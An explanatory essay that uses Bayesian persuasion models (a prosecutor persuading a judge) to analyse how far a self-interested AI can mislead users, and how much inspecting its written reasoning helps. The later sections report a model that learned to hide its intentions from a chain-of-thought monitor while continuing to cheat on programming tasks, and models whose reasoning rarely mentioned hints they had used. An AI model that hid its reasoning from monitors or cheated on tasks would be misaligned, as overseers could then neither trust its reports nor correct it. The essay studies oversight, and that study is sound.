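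A user who allows for such interference is harder to persuade, just as the judge stops convicting once the prosecutor can interfere too often. But if the judge believes the test results and the operator has the system report every defendant as guilty, she convicts everyone and is right only 30 percent of the time, instead of 70 percent. Without commitment, a system therefore has less influence over users who know the operator can interfere, and more over users who don't.

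Real commitment may not help the user much either. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider an AI that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and commits to a reporting rule. The user's goal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible, while the AI's goal is to get her to answer "yes" as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the rule that is best for the AI at most halves the number of mistakes she would make without it.

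Suppose the true answer to each question is "yes" with probability 0.3, so she would be right 70 percent of the time by always saying "no". She scores one point for each correct answer, and the AI scores one point each time she says "yes". Their combined score on a question is at most 2 if the true answer is "yes" and at most 1 if it is "no", so it averages at most 1.3.

The AI can always get at least 0.51 of this by showing her the true set of answers alongside another set drawn at random from the prior, without saying which is which. Wherever either set contains a "yes", she is at least 50 percent sure that "yes" is right and is willing to say it. The probability that at least one set contains a "yes" is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Since the AI's best rule does at least this well, she can be right at most 1.3 − 0.51 = 79 percent of the time.

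If the questions are unrelated, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each one as the prosecutor treats a defendant. Related answers can help her, because a report that misleads her about one question may reveal too much about another. In an example with six related questions, Yachbes and Tardos find that the AI's best rule raises her score by 26 percent.

### Reading the system's reasoning

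Advisors in these models keep their reasoning to themselves. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it or have another system read it. This inspection should weaken a dishonest system's influence, but perhaps not if it catches only some of the system's lies.

*An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) describes a form of fact-checking that replaces each false report with the truth with a known probability. With two states, this becomes a model that Ederer and Min published in 2022. Suppose that inspecting the prosecutor's reasoning works in the same way, and that he adapts to it:

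| Share of lies that inspection exposes | Innocent defendants he tries to incriminate | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 30% | 61% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 86% |
| 95% | 100% | 34% | 97% |

When inspection exposes half of the prosecutor's lies, he tells twice as many as he would without inspection. The same number go undetected, so the judge gains nothing. She gains only when inspection exposes more than 4/7 of his lies, because he then already lies about every innocent defendant and cannot lie more to compensate.

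Less reliable inspection can still help in other circumstances. If the prosecutor didn't know about the inspection and kept to his original plan, exposing half of his lies would make the judge right 85 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that he loses only that one conviction when he is caught. A developer who could retrain or withdraw an AI system after a single lie would give it a stronger reason to be honest.

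An AI model's written reasoning is informative but incomplete. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the problem more directly in the same year by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Both rates are below 4/7, but they measure how often these older models mentioned a hint they had used, not how often an inspector would catch a system trying to mislead its user.
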